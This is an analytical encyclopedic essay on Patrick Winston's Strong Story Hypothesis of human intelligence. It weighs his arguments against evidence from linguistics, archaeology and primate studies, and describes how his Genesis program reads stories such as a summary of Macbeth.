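# Patrick Winston's Strong Story Hypothesis of human intelligence

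## What Winston claimed and how he argued for it

The Strong Story Hypothesis is the proposal that human intelligence differs from that of other primates because people have mechanisms for telling, understanding and recombining stories, and other primates do not. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997, put it forward in 2011. He and his students built a story-understanding program, Genesis, to explore it. He was still publishing on it in December 2018, seven months before he died.

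### A question AI had not asked

By 2011 engineers could build machines that beat skilled adults at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but nobody could build one with the common sense of a child. In *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis*, Winston started from that gap and reviewed the existing research programmes. Alan Turing had treated human intelligence as a matter of symbolic reasoning. Marvin Minsky, Winston's former teacher, described many ways of thinking, arranged in layers from instinct up to self-conscious reflection. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to get insect-level intelligence working first. Others tried to imitate neurons or relied on statistics. Winston thought all of this work had succeeded as engineering but had not produced a theory of how people think. He thought the field lacked an approach that began by asking what makes humans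 different from other primates and from their own early ancestors.

In a 2015 lecture, Winston traced AI's early focus on reasoning to Turing, who as a mathematician saw reasoning as the supreme human ability and so asked how a computer could be made to reason. The field followed him for twenty or thirty years. Winston himself approached the subject by visiting the zoo on his regular trips to San Diego, where he would look at the orangutans and wonder why they were inside and he was outside. He had already sorted his rivals by their bets about intelligence in *Lecture 19*, which he gave to undergraduates in the autumn of 2010. Some bet that intelligence is problem solving, others that it is the manipulation of symbols or that it depends on common sense, and Brooks bet that once a machine is as smart as an insect, the rest will be easy.

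Finding what makes humans different may not fully explain how they think. Human thought could depend mostly on machinery shared with chimpanzees, with only a small addition setting people apart. Winston seems to have accepted this. In *The next 50 years* (Winston, 2012), he paired the question of what is different with the question of what is the same.

### From combined concepts to imagination

Winston answered the first question with the Strong Story Hypothesis: "The mechanisms that enable humans to tell, understand ..."

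Winston supported the hypothesis with a conjectured history. It starts with the ability to combine two concepts into a third, without limit and without disturbing the original two. The linguist Noam Chomsky regards this ability, which linguists call merge, as uniquely human. Winston believed that merge first let people describe events, and that they then learned to string the descriptions into stories. Next, they became able to move around in a remembered story, backward to explain how something came about and forward to predict what would follow. Finally, they began to combine old stories into new ones about things nobody had witnessed, which Winston thought gave rise to imagination.

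He introduced this sequence with the words "I believe", which is about as strong a claim as his evidence supports. He cited Chomsky and the paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's account of early art, but these bear only on the first step, the arrival of symbolic thought. Someone could accept that only humans combine concepts without limit and still think that the ability led just as directly to planning or counting, with stories as one product among several.

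Winston gave a shorter version of the claim the year before, in *Lecture 18*. He told his students that the symbolic ability enabled people to tell and understand stories, and that this is what separates us from the other primates. He did not yet mention recombination. To explain why sequence matters, he noted that musicians find it hard to restart a piece from the middle of a measure and have to go back to the beginning of the measure or the phrase. He took this as a sign that memory, at least for music, is sequential, and he thought that events in a sequence are far easier to handle than events in a vast spreading network.

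### The argument from education

In the 2011 paper, Winston also drew on education to argue for giving stories such a large role. Children hear fairy tales. Later they study history, literature and religious texts, and students of law, medicine, business and engineering work through cases. Winston wrote that even following a recipe is a special case of story understanding. In the 2015 lecture he added the example of his colleague Gerald Sussman, who teaches circuit theory by telling the story of a signal that comes in from the left, gets through a capacitor and reaches the base of a transistor.

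All this makes a good case that people teach with stories and learn from them, but it can't show that stories are the foundation of thought. A culture might put its knowledge into stories because they are easy to remember, while understanding that knowledge depends on other abilities. Sussman's students presumably also have to calculate a voltage, and nothing in the example suggests that the algebra is a story. In June 2014 an audience member at a summer course raised roughly this point, asking about other languages for describing things like circuits. Winston (2014), in *The Story Understanding Story*, took the question to cover doing mathematics as well. He replied that his group had illustrations for medicine, business and law, which people learn from cases, but only "gut feelings" for the rest. He suspected that each domain would have its own kind of recipe, "but we haven't proved anything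 yet."

### Kisses, gloves and common sense

Stories leave most things out, so a reader has to supply the missing common sense. Winston proposed, in his Directed Perception Hypothesis, that much of this common sense comes from our ability to point our perceptual systems at real and imagined events to answer questions about them. He didn't think it came from the web or from hand-built databases, because people know a great deal that nobody has ever told them or written down.

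His simplest example is "John kissed Mary. Did John touch Mary?" On Winston's account, the listener imagines the kiss and sees the contact in the imagined scene. The listener can then store the result as a rule and skip the imagining next time. In the second example, a real incident, a friend who was helping Winston install a table saw told him never to wear gloves when using it. Winston was mystified for a moment, then pictured a glove catching in the blade. He had never seen or heard of such an accident, but imagining it once settled his behaviour for good. In the 2014 talk, he calculated that someone who picked up a thousand facts an hour, ten hours a day, for twenty years would have about 73 million of them. Winston thought that was only a fraction of what a person can potentially know by imagining things as the need arises.

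Both examples rest on introspection. Winston says the saw episode "did not feel like any sort of formal reasoning", but how a thought feels is weak evidence about the mechanism that produced it. The kiss example is weaker, since a listener could answer from the meaning of the word alone. The saw example is harder to explain away, because Winston got from a bare warning to a specific and vivid reason for it. But he might have reached the same conclusion from general knowledge about loose cloth and spinning machinery, without picturing anything.

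Winston called his two hypotheses inseparable. He argued that story understanding without perception would be symbol manipulation that relies too heavily on what people have put into words. Perception could trigger a reflex without story understanding, but it could not link events together, and so could not explain or predict. This gives reason to think each ability is much more valuable with the other, but it doesn't show that neither can exist alone. By 2015 Winston was less sure himself, and told his audience that he was "a little agnostic" about whether a machine without perception could be really intelligent. He guessed that a little perception might be enough.

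In his slides for the same lecture, *The Story Understanding Story*, Winston (2015) restated the Directed Perception Hypothesis to say that the mechanisms that let us direct our perceptual faculties, and hallucinate with them, "separate our intelligence from that of other primates". He used the same wording for stories. If both abilities separate us from other primates, stories can't be the whole difference.

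### The inner language and the social animal

In *The Right Way*, Winston (2012) set out four hypotheses, up from two in 2011. The first was now the Inner Language Hypothesis, which had appeared in the 2011 paper only in the closing list of contributions. It holds that people think in a symbolic inner language, distinct from spoken languages such as English, and use it to build descriptions of situations and events that are "far beyond the reach of other primates". Winston reworded the Strong Story Hypothesis to match, saying that the inner language "enables us to tell, understand, and recombine stories". He held that it also directs perception.

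Winston's fourth hypothesis, the Social Animal Hypothesis, is that our social nature amplifies the value of the other abilities. He reasoned that the inner language must have come before the outer one, because there is no point in talking if you have nothing to say or nobody to say it to. He didn't think being social was enough, since other bipedal primates, including the Neanderthals, were social too and, on his reading, never became symbolic. He later extended the idea to talking to oneself, citing a study by the psychologist Michelene Chi in which only about eight students solved physics problems aloud. The better half scored twice as high as the worse half and made about 35 remarks to themselves, compared with 10 for the worse half. Winston pointed out that the result didn't show whether making weak students talk more would help them.

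Winston's claims about how reasoning depends on stories are hard to reconcile. In *The Right Way*, he explained why the four hypotheses belong together, writing that an inner language without story understanding or directed perception "might enable some sort of reasoning, but not much educability". If so, some reasoning does not need stories. Yet in the same paper he called story understanding the foundation of all human thinking, and in *The next 50 years*, also from 2012, he described reasoning as "just a special case of story understanding".

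### Two claims that can come apart

Winston made two claims under the name "Strong Story Hypothesis". In the formal statement, he claimed that the story mechanisms set humans apart from other primates. In the surrounding discussion, from 2011 onward, he also claimed that story understanding is "the centrally important foundation for all human thinking".

The uniqueness claim and the foundation claim could each be true without the other. If only humans tell stories, but they find their way home, judge quantities and plan a meal with mechanisms they share with apes, then only the uniqueness claim is true. Only the foundation claim is true if all human thinking runs on story mechanisms and chimpanzees have the same mechanisms but lack the memory or the speech to do much with them. The two claims also call for different evidence. Testing uniqueness requires comparisons between species. Supporting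 the foundation claim requires showing that story mechanisms are at work in tasks that don't look like stories, such as arithmetic, and preferably that the tasks suffer when the mechanisms fail.

Winston's confidence in the hypothesis varied considerably, with no steady trend. In the abstract of the 2011 paper, he called it only "an important part of the answer". In June 2014, in the abstract of *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System* (Winston 2014), he called story understanding "perhaps the most important differentiator" of human intelligence, and on the first page he called it "the key difference between us and all other primates, living and extinct". That same month he told the summer course that orangutans can't tell stories, "at least not to the same degree", which implies that humans differ in how much of the ability they have. Four years later, in a long report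 called *The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes 2018), Winston and his MIT colleague Dylan Holmes repeated the 2011 statement almost word for word. They also made the foundation claim more definite, proposing that story understanding provides the substrate for problem solving and everything that problem solving makes possible, an ordering that other researchers dispute.

### What counts as a story

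The strength of both claims depends on what a story is, which Winston did not define in 2011. In 2018, Winston and Holmes defined an inner story as a set of "complex, highly nested symbolic descriptions" of what things are like, how they are related and what happens to them. The descriptions are connected by what they call constraints, in which one event causes another, makes it possible or comes before it. Nesting means that one description can be part of another. In their example, a hawk is hunting above a field, a squirrel appears, and John thinks the hawk will try to catch the squirrel. The description of the catching is part of the description of the trying, which is part of the description of John's thought.

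Winston and Holmes reserve the term "inner story" for stories in a merge-enabled inner language, which rats, dogs and chimpanzees either lack or do not have "on anything close to human level". Winston knew of work by the neuroscientist Matt Wilson showing that rats replay their path through a maze while they sleep, and that on reaching food they replay it backward, as if trying to remember how they got there. That looks a lot like moving backward through a remembered story. Winston and Holmes have no doubt that rats remember useful sequences, and they don't mind if others call those sequences inner stories.

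For people, the definition of a story is broad. An inner story doesn't need a narrative arc, a beginning, middle and end, or the kind of point that the narrative scholar Livia Polanyi held a story should have. The outer story that gives rise to it can be a diagram or a cartoon. In the 2014 talk, Winston extended the definition to include recipes. He said that to count the African countries on the equator, you follow the line across a map with your eyes and count, which is following a recipe, a kind of story.

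This breadth makes both claims easier to defend but less informative. If a story has to be in the inner language, and only humans have the inner language, then only humans have stories by definition. The uniqueness claim then adds little to the Inner Language Hypothesis, and the relevant evidence is evidence about merge. The foundation claim also loses content. If any set of nested descriptions with causal or temporal links is a story, then a proof or a travel plan probably qualifies, and a researcher who thinks intelligence is problem solving could accept that all thinking rests on stories without changing her view. A more informative version of the claim has to specify particular mechanisms that understanding *Macbeth* and solving an equation have in common. Winston and Holmes do propose some, chiefly quick inferences from common-sense rules and a search for larger themes, and these can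 be tested in a way that the definition alone cannot.

### Going beyond Schank

Before Winston, the AI researcher Roger Schank and his students had built a research programme around stories, writing story-understanding programs since the 1970s. Winston credited them in every major version of his argument. In 2011 he wrote that Schank's work had presumed that stories are important, whereas he was proposing that story understanding is the foundation of all human thinking.

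That gives Schank too little credit. Winston and Holmes later wrote that, like Schank, they view story-processing as "fundamental to human cognition". The remaining differences they list are mostly technical. Schank's programs kept a library of scripts, which describe what typically happens on an occasion such as a restaurant visit, while Genesis keeps a library of particular stories it has already processed. Schank also translated everything into about a dozen primitive acts, while Winston preferred a richer inner language with many kinds of description. On the theoretical side, Winston added the comparison with other primates and the proposal that the ability to combine concepts without limit made stories possible.

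## Merge, symbols and human evolution

Merge, the ability that Winston thought made stories possible, is a simple operation that combines two items into a set. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of "the" and "apples", which combine to form {the, apples}. Merge can then be applied to its own result. Adding "ate" gives {ate, {the, apples}}, adding "boys" gives {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}, and the process can continue indefinitely.

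Merge can also reuse something already inside the set. From {boys, {eat, what}} it produces {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. On this account, that is why the "what" in "Guess what boys eat" comes before "boys" but refers to the thing eaten. Chomsky and the MIT computer scientist Robert Berwick, who co-wrote the paper, think that merge and a general pressure for efficient computation account for much of human syntax. The sets have no order, so {the, apples} is the same set as {apples, the}. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, call this an essential property of merge. It matters for a theory about stories because the order of events in a story counts.

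### From a loop in the brain to a story

In 2011 Winston took from Chomsky only the claim that merge is unique to humans. By 2018 he also had a biological account. Berwick and Chomsky had proposed in *Why Only Us* (2016) that merge needs a complete ring of nerve fibres connecting the part of the temporal lobe where the brain presumably stores words to Broca's area, a frontal region involved in syntax. In newborns the fibres to Broca's area lack their insulating sheath, and these fibres start working at about two or three years old. In macaques, two of the tracts come very close but don't meet. Berwick and Chomsky acknowledged that this was speculation. Winston and Holmes concluded that evolution had only to complete a loop "that is almost complete in other primates", and hypothesized that this small change "enables a giant increase in intelligence".

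Newer scans weaken the case that the loop is unique to humans. In *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 chimpanzees after death, at up to 46 times the resolution of earlier work. They looked for a branch of the main language tract that most researchers had thought only humans have, one that reaches the middle temporal gyrus. They found it in all 20 animals with one tracing method and in eight with another. The branch was weak, however. On the left side of the chimpanzee brain, a neighbouring branch that links hearing to movement was about 14 times stronger, while in humans the middle temporal branch was about six times stronger than its neighbour. If chimpanzees already have the connection, completing the loop can't be what gave humans merge, although strengthening the connection past some threshold still might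 be.

Winston himself added the step from merge to stories. Chomsky's claim covers nested expressions, but not the links of cause, means and time that make them into a story. Merge can supply the form of such a link by combining "Macbeth angered Macduff" and "Macduff killed Macbeth" into a larger description built around "because". But merge alone isn't enough for stories, because it doesn't determine which events belong together, and its sets are unordered, so the sequence has to come from somewhere else.

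### When did people become symbolic?

Winston took his chronology from Tattersall. In the 2011 paper, he reported that for perhaps 100,000 years our ancestors had fairly modern bodies but, like the Neanderthals, could only make simple stone tools and work with fire. Then, about 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, they became symbolic rather suddenly, probably in southern Africa and possibly in a population of a few thousand or a few hundred. The evidence was art, such as the drilled shell jewellery from Blombos Cave in South Africa and the paintings at Lascaux. Tattersall thought an evolutionary accident had released the power of faculties that evolved for other purposes. In 2018 Winston and Holmes, still citing Tattersall, put the arrival of the inner language at about 80,000 years ago.

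Tattersall's own dates have moved further back. In 2014 he and his co-authors counted pierced shell beads about 100,000 years old among the earliest undisputed symbolic objects, while admitting that the inference from such objects to language is "necessarily quite indirect". In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025), he, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues used genetic evidence instead. They reasoned that because every living human population has language, the capacity must be older than the first lasting split in our species, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and everyone else. From 15 genetic studies, they dated that split to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The studies' ranges run from 53,000 to 210,000 years, and the argument assumes that the capacity did not arise later in one group and spread by interbreeding.

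That is about twice the age Winston gave in 2011, but it does little to weaken his argument, because Miyagawa and colleagues are dating the capacity for language. They place the routine use of symbols later, from about 100,000 years ago. They also mention a proposal that language existed as a purely internal system long before anyone spoke it, which is close to Winston's view that the inner language came first.

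Beads and engraved ochre may show that people used symbols, but they don't depict events. The best archaeological evidence of storytelling comes from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. In *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* (2024), Adhi Oktaviana and colleagues described a painting at least 51,200 years old in which human-like figures seem to interact with a pig. In 2026 Oktaviana and colleagues reported a hand stencil from the same region that is at least 67,800 years old, but it doesn't depict an event. Both are minimum ages because the researchers dated mineral crusts that formed on top of the paint. Spoken stories leave no trace, so storytelling could be far older than the oldest picture of a story.

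Winston's distinction between us and the Neanderthals is less well supported. Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues (2018) dated crusts over paintings in three Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, some 20,000 years before modern humans seem to have arrived there. Other archaeologists dispute the dates. Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson had already argued in *On the antiquity of language* (2013) that language evolved slowly and is much older than most researchers assume, and that Neanderthals had considerable capacity for it. Miyagawa and colleagues accept that Neanderthals buried their dead and decorated their bodies, but regard these practices as sporadic.

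Researchers also disagree about how suddenly merge arrived. Berwick and Chomsky hold that merge is too simple to exist in part, so it must have appeared in a single step, though they agree that many steps came before it. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that an operation can be simple to define without having arisen in a single mutation. Bart de Boer and colleagues calculated the probabilities in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020). They found that a mutation with a huge benefit is more likely to spread once it occurs, but is so unlikely to occur that several mutations of moderate effect are a more likely explanation.

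Winston's argument depends on only part of the chronology he used. His comparison with living apes works for any change after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, roughly seven million years ago. The foundation claim doesn't depend on a date either, because it is about how people think now. The late date matters for his contrast with Neanderthals and with early members of our own species. Suddenness matters because it makes a single cause plausible. If the difference built up through many small changes over several hundred thousand years, better memory or better cooperation could have contributed as much as merge, and there is less reason to single out one mechanism.

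### Do other primates combine symbols?

Winston and Holmes relied on the linguist Charles Yang for the claim that chimpanzees lack merge. In *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, Yang (2013) first considered toddlers, who use only 20 to 40 percent of their singular nouns with both "a" and "the". Some researchers had concluded from this that toddlers memorize phrases and have no general rule. But the figure is 25 percent in a large collection of printed English, and professional writers certainly have a grammar.

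Yang's explanation was that most nouns are rare, so even a speaker who combines words freely gets few chances to use each noun both ways. He calculated how much variety to expect from such a speaker. Suppose a noun makes up a share *p* of *n* recorded phrases, and "a" and "the" make up shares *x* and *y* of the articles. The chance that the noun appears with both is then

1 − (1 − *px*)ⁿ − (1 − *py*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

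The two subtracted terms cover the cases where the noun never appears with one of the articles, and the last term corrects for counting twice the case where it never appears at all. If a noun has a one percent chance of appearing in each of 100 phrases, and the articles are equally common, the probability that it appears with both is only about 15 percent.

Yang's prediction, averaged over all the nouns, matched nine samples of children's speech and the printed collection almost exactly, with an agreement score of 0.977 out of 1. He also simulated a learner that memorizes phrases from 1.1 million utterances addressed to children, and it produced too little variety to match any of the children. Yang then analyzed the signing of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned about 125 signs of American Sign Language and produced thousands of combinations, mostly of two signs. Nim's combinations were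 much less varied than a rule would produce (p < 0.004).

This is good evidence that Nim wasn't using a grammar, but it doesn't show as much as Winston wanted it to. Nim was one animal, and his signing is the only ape record that researchers have made public. Yang's test also covers only pairs, so even the children who passed it didn't show that they could merge a pair with something else. And the test measures outward signing, while Winston's claim is about an inner language. Lyn et al. (2011) compared symbol combinations in children, bonobos and chimpanzees and reached a conclusion more favorable to the apes. In a passage that Patkowski quotes, they concluded that both ape species have the foundation for roughly what a child does in the second year of life.

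Wild bonobos briefly looked like a stronger counterexample. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, argued that bonobos combine calls so that one changes the meaning of the other. Berthet (2025), in the abstract of the talk *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, contrasted "blond dancer", where the meanings add up, with "bad dancer", where "bad" modifies "dancer". The team recorded 735 observations of calls from 30 bonobos, noted up to 336 features of the circumstances each time, and mapped the calls so that those made in similar circumstances lay close together. They interpreted a high hoot ("pay attention to me") followed by a low hoot ("I am excited") as something like "pay attention to me, I am in distress".

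In *Structure without semantics* (August 2026), Wartel, Lind and colleagues ran the same analysis on random data. They found significant relationships in 34.5 percent of the runs, and in 84.3 percent when they kept the gaps in the original records. Their own test on the real data found no more separation between call types than chance would produce (p = 0.26). They counted a run as a false positive if any of several comparisons was significant, which raises the rate. And with only 5 to 18 recordings of each combination, a null result can't show that bonobos lack the ability. Still, the bonobo claim has lost its statistical support. Even if that support is restored, the claim concerns only pairs of calls, and nobody has shown a bonobo combining a pair with anything else.

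A study of baboons gives closer evidence about the inner language because it doesn't rely on the animals' own signals. In *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)*, Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues (2022) found that baboons could learn to associate a blue patch with blue objects, and could also learn to associate it with everything that wasn't blue. The researchers took this as evidence that baboons can represent "not blue", which combines two concepts. If they are right, other primates can combine some concepts in their heads, and humans must differ in being able to combine them without limit, as Chomsky said.

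### Order and make-believe

If merge doesn't supply order, memory for order may be a more direct test of Winston's step to stories. Johan Lind, who co-wrote the bonobo reanalysis, had earlier studied this memory with other colleagues in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023). They tried to teach bonobos to distinguish two stimuli shown in one order from the same two in reverse. The bonobos still failed after more than 2,000 trials, while people learned the task almost at once.

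Lind's experiment probably supports the uniqueness claim better than any other animal result, since a creature that can't remember which of two things came first will struggle to follow a plot. But it also suggests a rival explanation, in which sequence memory sets humans apart and merge is a later or separate addition. The result is also hard to reconcile with the rats that replay their route through a maze. Perhaps animals can remember the order of places they have walked through but not the order of arbitrary images, though Lind's experiment doesn't settle that.

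Imagination comes last in Winston's sequence and results from recombining stories. Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested an early form of it in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (2026). An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He chose the correct cup in about two trials out of three. When offered both real and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so he doesn't seem to have confused the two.

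Kanzi had spent his life among people and had learned to use symbols, so the result may not hold for other bonobos. The task also involved tracking one imaginary thing through one or two changes, which is much simpler than inventing a story. But if an ape without merge can do that, at least some imagination doesn't come from recombining stories, and Winston's sequence has a step in the wrong order.

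### Thinking after language is lost

Studies of brain damage bear on the foundation claim. In *Language and thought are not the same thing* (2016), Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley reviewed research on people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language. These people can still add and subtract, solve logic problems, work out what someone else is thinking and find their way around. In healthy adults, the brain's language areas respond strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic. Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that complex thought, including symbolic thought, does not require language.

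Some evidence points the other way. Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson (1999) hid an object in a corner of a room with one blue wall and had adults turn around until they lost their bearings. The adults normally combined the room's shape with the wall's colour and went to the correct corner. When they had to repeat a recorded passage aloud while searching, they did no better than young children, who use only the shape. Language may join the two kinds of information, but repeating speech could also take up too much attention.

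Winston and Holmes knew of Fedorenko and Varley's review. They conjectured that people with aphasia lose the machinery for translating to and from English, while their inner language and their ability to understand stories stay relatively intact. This conjecture is coherent and follows from the distinction Winston had been making since 2011, but it makes the foundation claim very hard to refute, because any patient's reasoning, good or bad, can be explained by supposing that the inner language survived or was damaged.

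The reply is also hard to reconcile with the anatomical loop. Global aphasia usually follows extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal areas that the loop connects. If merge depends on the loop, many of these patients should have lost their inner language along with their English. If they still have it, merge must depend on something else, and completing the circuit would not explain it.

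Winston and Holmes allow that a story can consist only of pictures, so they could have made their conjecture testable. A researcher could show patients a wordless cartoon and ask them to put the panels in order or choose the ending. If a patient failed for reasons other than poor eyesight or attention but could still do arithmetic and logic, that would be strong evidence against the foundation claim.

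### A rival explanation: shared intentionality

The psychologist Michael Tomasello starts from cooperation, rather than merge or stories, to explain what makes humans different. He argues that people are unusually able to share goals and attention, so two people can do something together and both know that they are doing it together. On this view, language and culture grew out of such cooperation.

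In the best-known comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and chimpanzees did about equally well. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or learning a solution by watching someone, the children succeeded about 74 percent of the time and the apes about a third of the time. The apes were at a disadvantage because they had to learn from human experimenters. Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006) tested cooperation more directly by having an adult suddenly stop during a joint game. Young children tried to get the adult to start again, but the three chimpanzees in the study never did.

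Winston's Social Animal Hypothesis treats social life only as something that makes stories more valuable, while Tomasello treats it as primary. The 2007 results don't settle which view is right, because children of two and a half already talk, and Winston could attribute their advantage to language. Tomasello has the better case because babies begin pointing things out to other people at around their first birthday, months before they put two words together.

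## How the Genesis program reads a story

Winston and his students built Genesis because they believed nobody really understands an ability until they can write a program that has it. Genesis takes a short story in simple English, adds events the story leaves out, and searches the result for larger themes. The standard example in 2011 was a summary of *Macbeth* in 18 short sentences, including "Macbeth murders Duncan" and "Burnham Wood came to Dunsinane". The summary doesn't contain the word "revenge" or any synonym for it, but Genesis reports that the story involves revenge.

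### From English to the inner language

Each sentence first goes through START, a parser that Boris Katz and his students had developed over 25 years. Winston chose it over a popular statistical parser because START produces a network of relations between things, while the other parser produced a diagram of the grammar. Genesis then converts the network into its inner language, which has separate kinds of description for things such as goals, moods, possessions, movements and causes. One description can contain another, so "Lady Macbeth persuades Macbeth to want to become the king" yields a becoming inside a wanting inside a persuading. Winston thought merge gave people this ability, which programmers had to build into Genesis.

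Genesis gets its categories from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary from Princeton University. *Story Understanding in Genesis*, by Winston's student Low (2011), lists six senses of "hawk" that Genesis finds there, including a bird, a militarist and the act of peddling goods. Categories let a single rule cover many cases and help Genesis interpret ambiguous words. In an example from Winston and Holmes, Peter kills Paul "with Mary" in one sentence and "with a wrench" in another. Genesis uses one rule to label Mary an accomplice because she is a living thing, and another to label the wrench a weapon because it is an artifact.

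### Filling in what the story leaves out

Genesis adds the missing events by applying commonsense rules, which the researchers also write in English. The simplest are deduction rules, such as "If X kills Y, then Y becomes dead." Whenever the "if" part matches something in the story, Genesis adds the "then" part and links the two. The added event can trigger further rules. The resulting network of stated and inferred events is called the elaboration graph.

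In *Macbeth*, Macbeth's murder of Duncan counts as harming him. In the summary, Duncan is also Macduff's friend, and another deduction rule counts harm to a friend as harm to oneself. So Macbeth has harmed Macduff, and further rules make Macduff unhappy and angry.

Genesis can't deduce Macbeth's death from Macduff's anger, because people don't always kill those who anger them. It needs an explanation rule, which is marked by the word "may", as in Winston's example "Henry may want to kill James because Henry is angry at James." An explanation rule only links two events that are already in the story, and only if the later one has no other explanation. The summary includes Macduff's killing of Macbeth but gives no reason for it, so Genesis links the killing to the anger. According to Low, such a link means that one event contributed to the other in some way, which is a weaker claim than saying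 that one caused the other.

A third kind of rule, the censor rule, blocks inferences. Genesis normally infers that harm makes the victim unhappy, so it would conclude that Duncan is unhappy about his own murder. The censor rule "If James becomes dead, then James cannot become unhappy" prevents this.

By 2018 Winston and Holmes had seven kinds of rule. One new kind deliberately uses a logical fallacy, letting Genesis infer that one event caused another because it came just before it. Genesis can link "John became rich" to "George became angry" if the second sentence comes straight after the first, but not if a sunny day and some birdsong come between them. Readers do something similar, and writers rely on it when they leave out "because". With another new kind, Genesis adds a cause that the story doesn't mention, for example by presuming that anyone who commits murder is insane.

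Writing the rules was harder than these examples suggest. Low wanted a rule for failure, which would apply when a character wants something and it doesn't happen. But it is hard to tell when something has not happened, since it might still happen in the next sentence. Low proposed counting an action as failed if it hadn't occurred by the end of the story or by the time the character died. The rule also had to account for characters who wanted to die, since their death fulfills that wish.

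### Finding revenge

With the elaboration graph complete, Genesis looks for concept patterns, an idea that Winston adapted from Wendy Lehnert's work on summarizing narratives. The 2011 paper gives the simpler of two patterns for revenge as follows:

> X and Y are entities. X's harming Y leads to Y's harming X.

"Leads to" allows any number of steps in between. Genesis starts from an act of harm and follows the links outward, checking events one link away, then two, until it finds one in which the victim harms the original offender. In *Macbeth*, Macbeth harms Macduff, Macduff becomes angry and kills Macbeth, and the killing harms Macbeth. Genesis also finds a Pyrrhic victory, because the murder that makes Macbeth king and makes him happy also leads to his death.

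The revenge path depends on the one explanation link, which the researchers added after early versions of Genesis failed to find revenge in *Macbeth*. Winston and Holmes recall that the failure puzzled the group until they saw that no unbroken path ran from the first harm to the second. They then wrote the rule that anger may lead to killing. Genesis also found Pyrrhic victories too often, until the group changed the pattern to require that the victor end up incapacitated and not merely harmed. The *Macbeth* result therefore shows that the group could find an at least plausible rule that produces the reading most people have, not that Genesis discovered revenge unaided.

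The same rules also worked, to some extent, on stories the group hadn't used to write them, which is stronger evidence than success on the original stories. By 2011 Winston had worked with about two dozen stories, using about two dozen commonsense rules and another dozen concept patterns. Genesis found revenge four times in three Shakespeare plots and four times in three summaries of cyberwars. It found suicide four times in Shakespeare and never in the cyberwars. Winston was surprised by how much Genesis could do with so little knowledge, but he didn't compare its counts with what human readers find in the same texts.

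The number of rules is also small partly because of the stories chosen. Low needed nearly 50 rules for a summary of Frank Herbert's science-fiction novel *Dune*, because the plot depends on alliances, territory and control of a scarce resource. The collection kept growing, and according to the 2018 report it had about 100 rules, a few dozen patterns and about 1,000 stories, most of them only a few sentences long.

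### Changing the reader

Two people can read the same story and disagree about it. Genesis can imitate this if the researchers change its rules, its patterns or its allegiance. Winston's example was the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, which followed Estonia's decision to relocate a war memorial. He gave Genesis two patterns, revenge and teaching a lesson, and in both of them one party harms another and is harmed in return. The pattern is revenge if the reader's ally struck first, and teaching a lesson if the reader's ally struck back. Estonia struck first, by insulting Russia, so Estonia's ally sees revenge and Russia's ally sees a lesson.

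The researchers chose the labels. By 2018, Winston and Holmes had Estonia's ally interpret much the same events as the "aggression of a bully." Both readings assume that Russia was the attacker, but in the 2011 text, only "someone" attacked Estonia's networks. The elaboration graph contains an attack by Russia, so Genesis must have inferred it. A human reader would probably draw the same conclusion, but might be less sure of it.

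Winston's other example has two readers called Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde. Jekyll sees Macduff's killing of Macbeth as insane violence, while Hyde sees it as revenge. The 2011 paper swaps their rules, giving Jekyll the rule about anger and Hyde the rule about insanity. In 2012 Winston corrected the rules but still reversed the descriptions, saying that Jekyll explains violence by the situation and Hyde explains it by character. The 2014 version, which has no such mistake, contrasts an Eastern reader, who sees the killing as a result of Macduff's situation, with a Western reader, who attributes it to insanity.

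The contrast comes from a study by the psychologists Morris and Peng. They asked Chinese and American graduate students at the University of Michigan about Lu, a Chinese student who had murdered a professor and a fellow student. On a scale starting at 1 for "not a cause", the Chinese students rated the glorification of violence in American films and television 3.6 on average, and the Americans rated it 1.5. Winston and Holmes had Genesis imitate both groups. When asked whether Lu killed the other student because America glorifies violence, the version that models a Chinese reader retrieves the belief that it does, adds this to the story and finds a path to the murder. The American version lacks this belief and answers no.

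This is a reasonable account of how a belief can shape a reading. It doesn't explain where the belief came from, since the researchers supplied it. It also reproduces only whether a connection is present, not how much weight people give that connection.

### Altering and recombining stories

The Strong Story Hypothesis also covers telling and recombining stories, and Genesis does a little of both. In one story from the 2018 report, George shoots his wife's lover, Alex, who has just brandished a knife. Genesis classifies the shooting as self-defense. When a user asks what would happen if Alex had not brandished the knife, Genesis deletes that event, analyzes the story again and reports spiteful violence instead.

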